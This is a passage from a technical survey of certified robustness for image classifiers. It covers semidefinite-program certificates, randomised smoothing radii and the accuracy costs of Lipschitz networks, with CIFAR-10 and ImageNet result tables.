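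A semidefinite program for this region, of the kind that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in 2018, can prove it. Here is the argument by hand. Each ReLU equals (v + |v|)/2, and |v| ≤ (v² + 1)/2 because (|v| − 1)² is never negative. The sum of the two outputs is therefore at most

x₁ + ½(x₁² + x₂²) + ½.

Since x₁ lies between −2 and 0, x₁² ≤ −2x₁. Also, x₂² ≤ 1. Substituting both gives 1. The solver finds suitable quadratic inequalities like these. Unlike LipSDP, which uses differences between two inputs, the program uses the values of the units, so it can account for the biases and the region.

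A drawback is that every image needs a separate program for each wrong class. If each took 55 seconds to solve, as LipSDP did on a small digit network, nine programs for each of 10,000 test images would take 57 days.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, lets the original network classify each copy, and returns the most common class. Write p_A for the probability of that class under noise and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The certified l2 radius is

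(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Brau and colleagues explain this as a Lipschitz certificate. For any base network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most 2/σ, so dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) by 2/σ gives the radius. The base network doesn't need a Lipschitz bound, so smoothing also works with networks that use standard attention.

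On the ramp, a noisy copy of x gets the label "high" if it lands above 0.5, which happens with probability Φ((x − 0.5)/σ). With two classes, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = x − 0.5. At x = 5 the radius is 4.5, the exact distance to the boundary, because the vote depends on that distance even where the original score is flat.

In practice p_A is unknown, and sampling can only give a lower bound on it that has some chance of being wrong. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ. For the ramp with σ = 1, the certificate drops from 4.5 to 3.81. A million copies with the same label would raise it to 4.35. The margin is therefore a statistical estimate, although the Lipschitz constant of 1/σ is certain.

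When the vote is nearly unanimous, smoothing can reach a much lower error rate without more samples. With the same 100,000 unanimous copies, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Hu and colleagues (2026) are therefore too pessimistic about such votes when they argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples.

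A stronger objection to randomized smoothing is the amount of computation it needs. Certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network, and most published tests use at most 1,000 images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times faster by following the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. A strict guarantee would also need a limit on the error of that approximation.

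Smoothing has produced higher certified accuracy at moderate radii. Hu and colleagues (2023) compared CHORD LiResNet with nine smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm:

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best smoothing result | 79.3 | 65.5 | 51.9 | 39.8 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt narrows the gap with smoothing but does not close it at every radius. Its certified accuracy is 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), so it can be no higher at 0.5, where smoothing leads by about ten points. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still ranks both approaches as the state of the art for l2 perturbations.

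Smoothing certificates can be conservative too. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD to the standard radius, which ignores the base network's smoothness. Using an estimate of that network's Lipschitz constant brought the radii closer to the PGD results, but the radii were no longer guaranteed. The paper adds that the attack should ideally target the smoothed classifier directly.

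These are the practical differences between the methods:

| Method | What it can establish | Computation per input | When it can help after a global bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | A proof or an adversarial example | Up to exponential in the number of switching units | Always, if it finishes |
| Linear bound propagation | A proof or no answer | A few passes for intervals, more for linear bounds | When few units switch within the radius |
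| Pointwise SDP | A proof or no answer | One large program per wrong class | When the network is small and linear bounds are too loose |
| Randomised smoothing | A radius with a small chance of error | Thousands of passes | When users can replace the network with its smoothed version |

A smoothing certificate cannot settle whether the original network's prediction was stable, because it applies to a different classifier.

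### Does certification cost accuracy?

Certifying an existing network does not change its predictions, so its accuracy stays the same. Replacing it with a network that has larger certified radii does lower accuracy, for several reasons, some of which have little to do with certification.

Loose bounds lower certified accuracy but not clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BRONet-M has 81.1% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy at radius 108/255, a gap of 40.7 points. AutoAttack found adversarial examples that account for 18.5 of those points, so that part of the gap is real vulnerability. The other 22.2 points could come from loose certificates, missed adversarial examples or both.

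The training objective also matters, because designers can give up clean accuracy to gain certified accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10, the large AOL network has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a certified accuracy of 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, while BRONet without generated images has 81.6% and 42.5%. These two networks also differ in other ways. The two versions of LipNeXt on ImageNet make a better comparison because they are the same size. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers the clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

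Many Lipschitz networks have also been too small, or too limited in design, to fit their training data. Hu and colleagues (2023) added eight dense layers to an earlier network and raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Both versions had the same Lipschitz limit, so the limit cannot explain the narrower version's lower accuracy. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not raise certified accuracy further.

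The BRONet paper's theoretical explanation is that a small Lipschitz constant L limits a network's complexity and so prevents it from reaching large margins on all the training images. The proof does not establish this for realistic data. It bounds complexity by the average length of the images multiplied by L/τ, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, and the margins in the paper stay below 2, so with L = 1 the bound is about 14 or more. The loss never exceeds 1, so a bound of 14 doesn't rule out a training loss of zero.

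Extra data makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues (2023) trained CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different mixtures of real images and images from a diffusion model. These are the certified accuracies at an l2 radius of 36/255:

| Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
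| 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The diffusion model learned from the same training images, so the gain did not require new photographs. A classifier pretrained on 940 million other images filtered out doubtful samples, but the filtering accounts for little of the improvement. At a ratio of 1 to 1, the unfiltered images already gave 76.1% and 47.3%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its capacity on outliers and images close to the decision boundary. They observed that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, which fits this explanation.

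LipNeXt's results also suggest a shortage of data. Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues (2026) call this robust overfitting. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised both accuracies. Small Lipschitz networks are probably limited by their capacity, and the largest ones by the amount of training data.

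Generated images also raise clean accuracy, by 6 points for LiResNet on CIFAR-10, so part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from certification came from training on too few images. The benefit is smaller on ImageNet, where two million generated images raised BRONet's clean accuracy by 3.0 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, another 20 points would take sixteen times as much data.

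The task itself can limit certified accuracy if a permitted perturbation turns an image of one class into an image of another. This is very unlikely at an l2 radius of 36/255. A perturbation of that size changes each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of one brightness level if spread evenly, or changes a single value by 36 levels if concentrated there, and a person would still recognise the picture in either case. The task therefore explains almost none of the 11-point difference between LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% and its certified accuracy of 81.7%.

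For larger perturbations the limit is less clear. Brau and colleagues report a scaling law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the current record. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is weak evidence for the limit, but it suggests that networks without certificates also need a great deal of compute to become robust.
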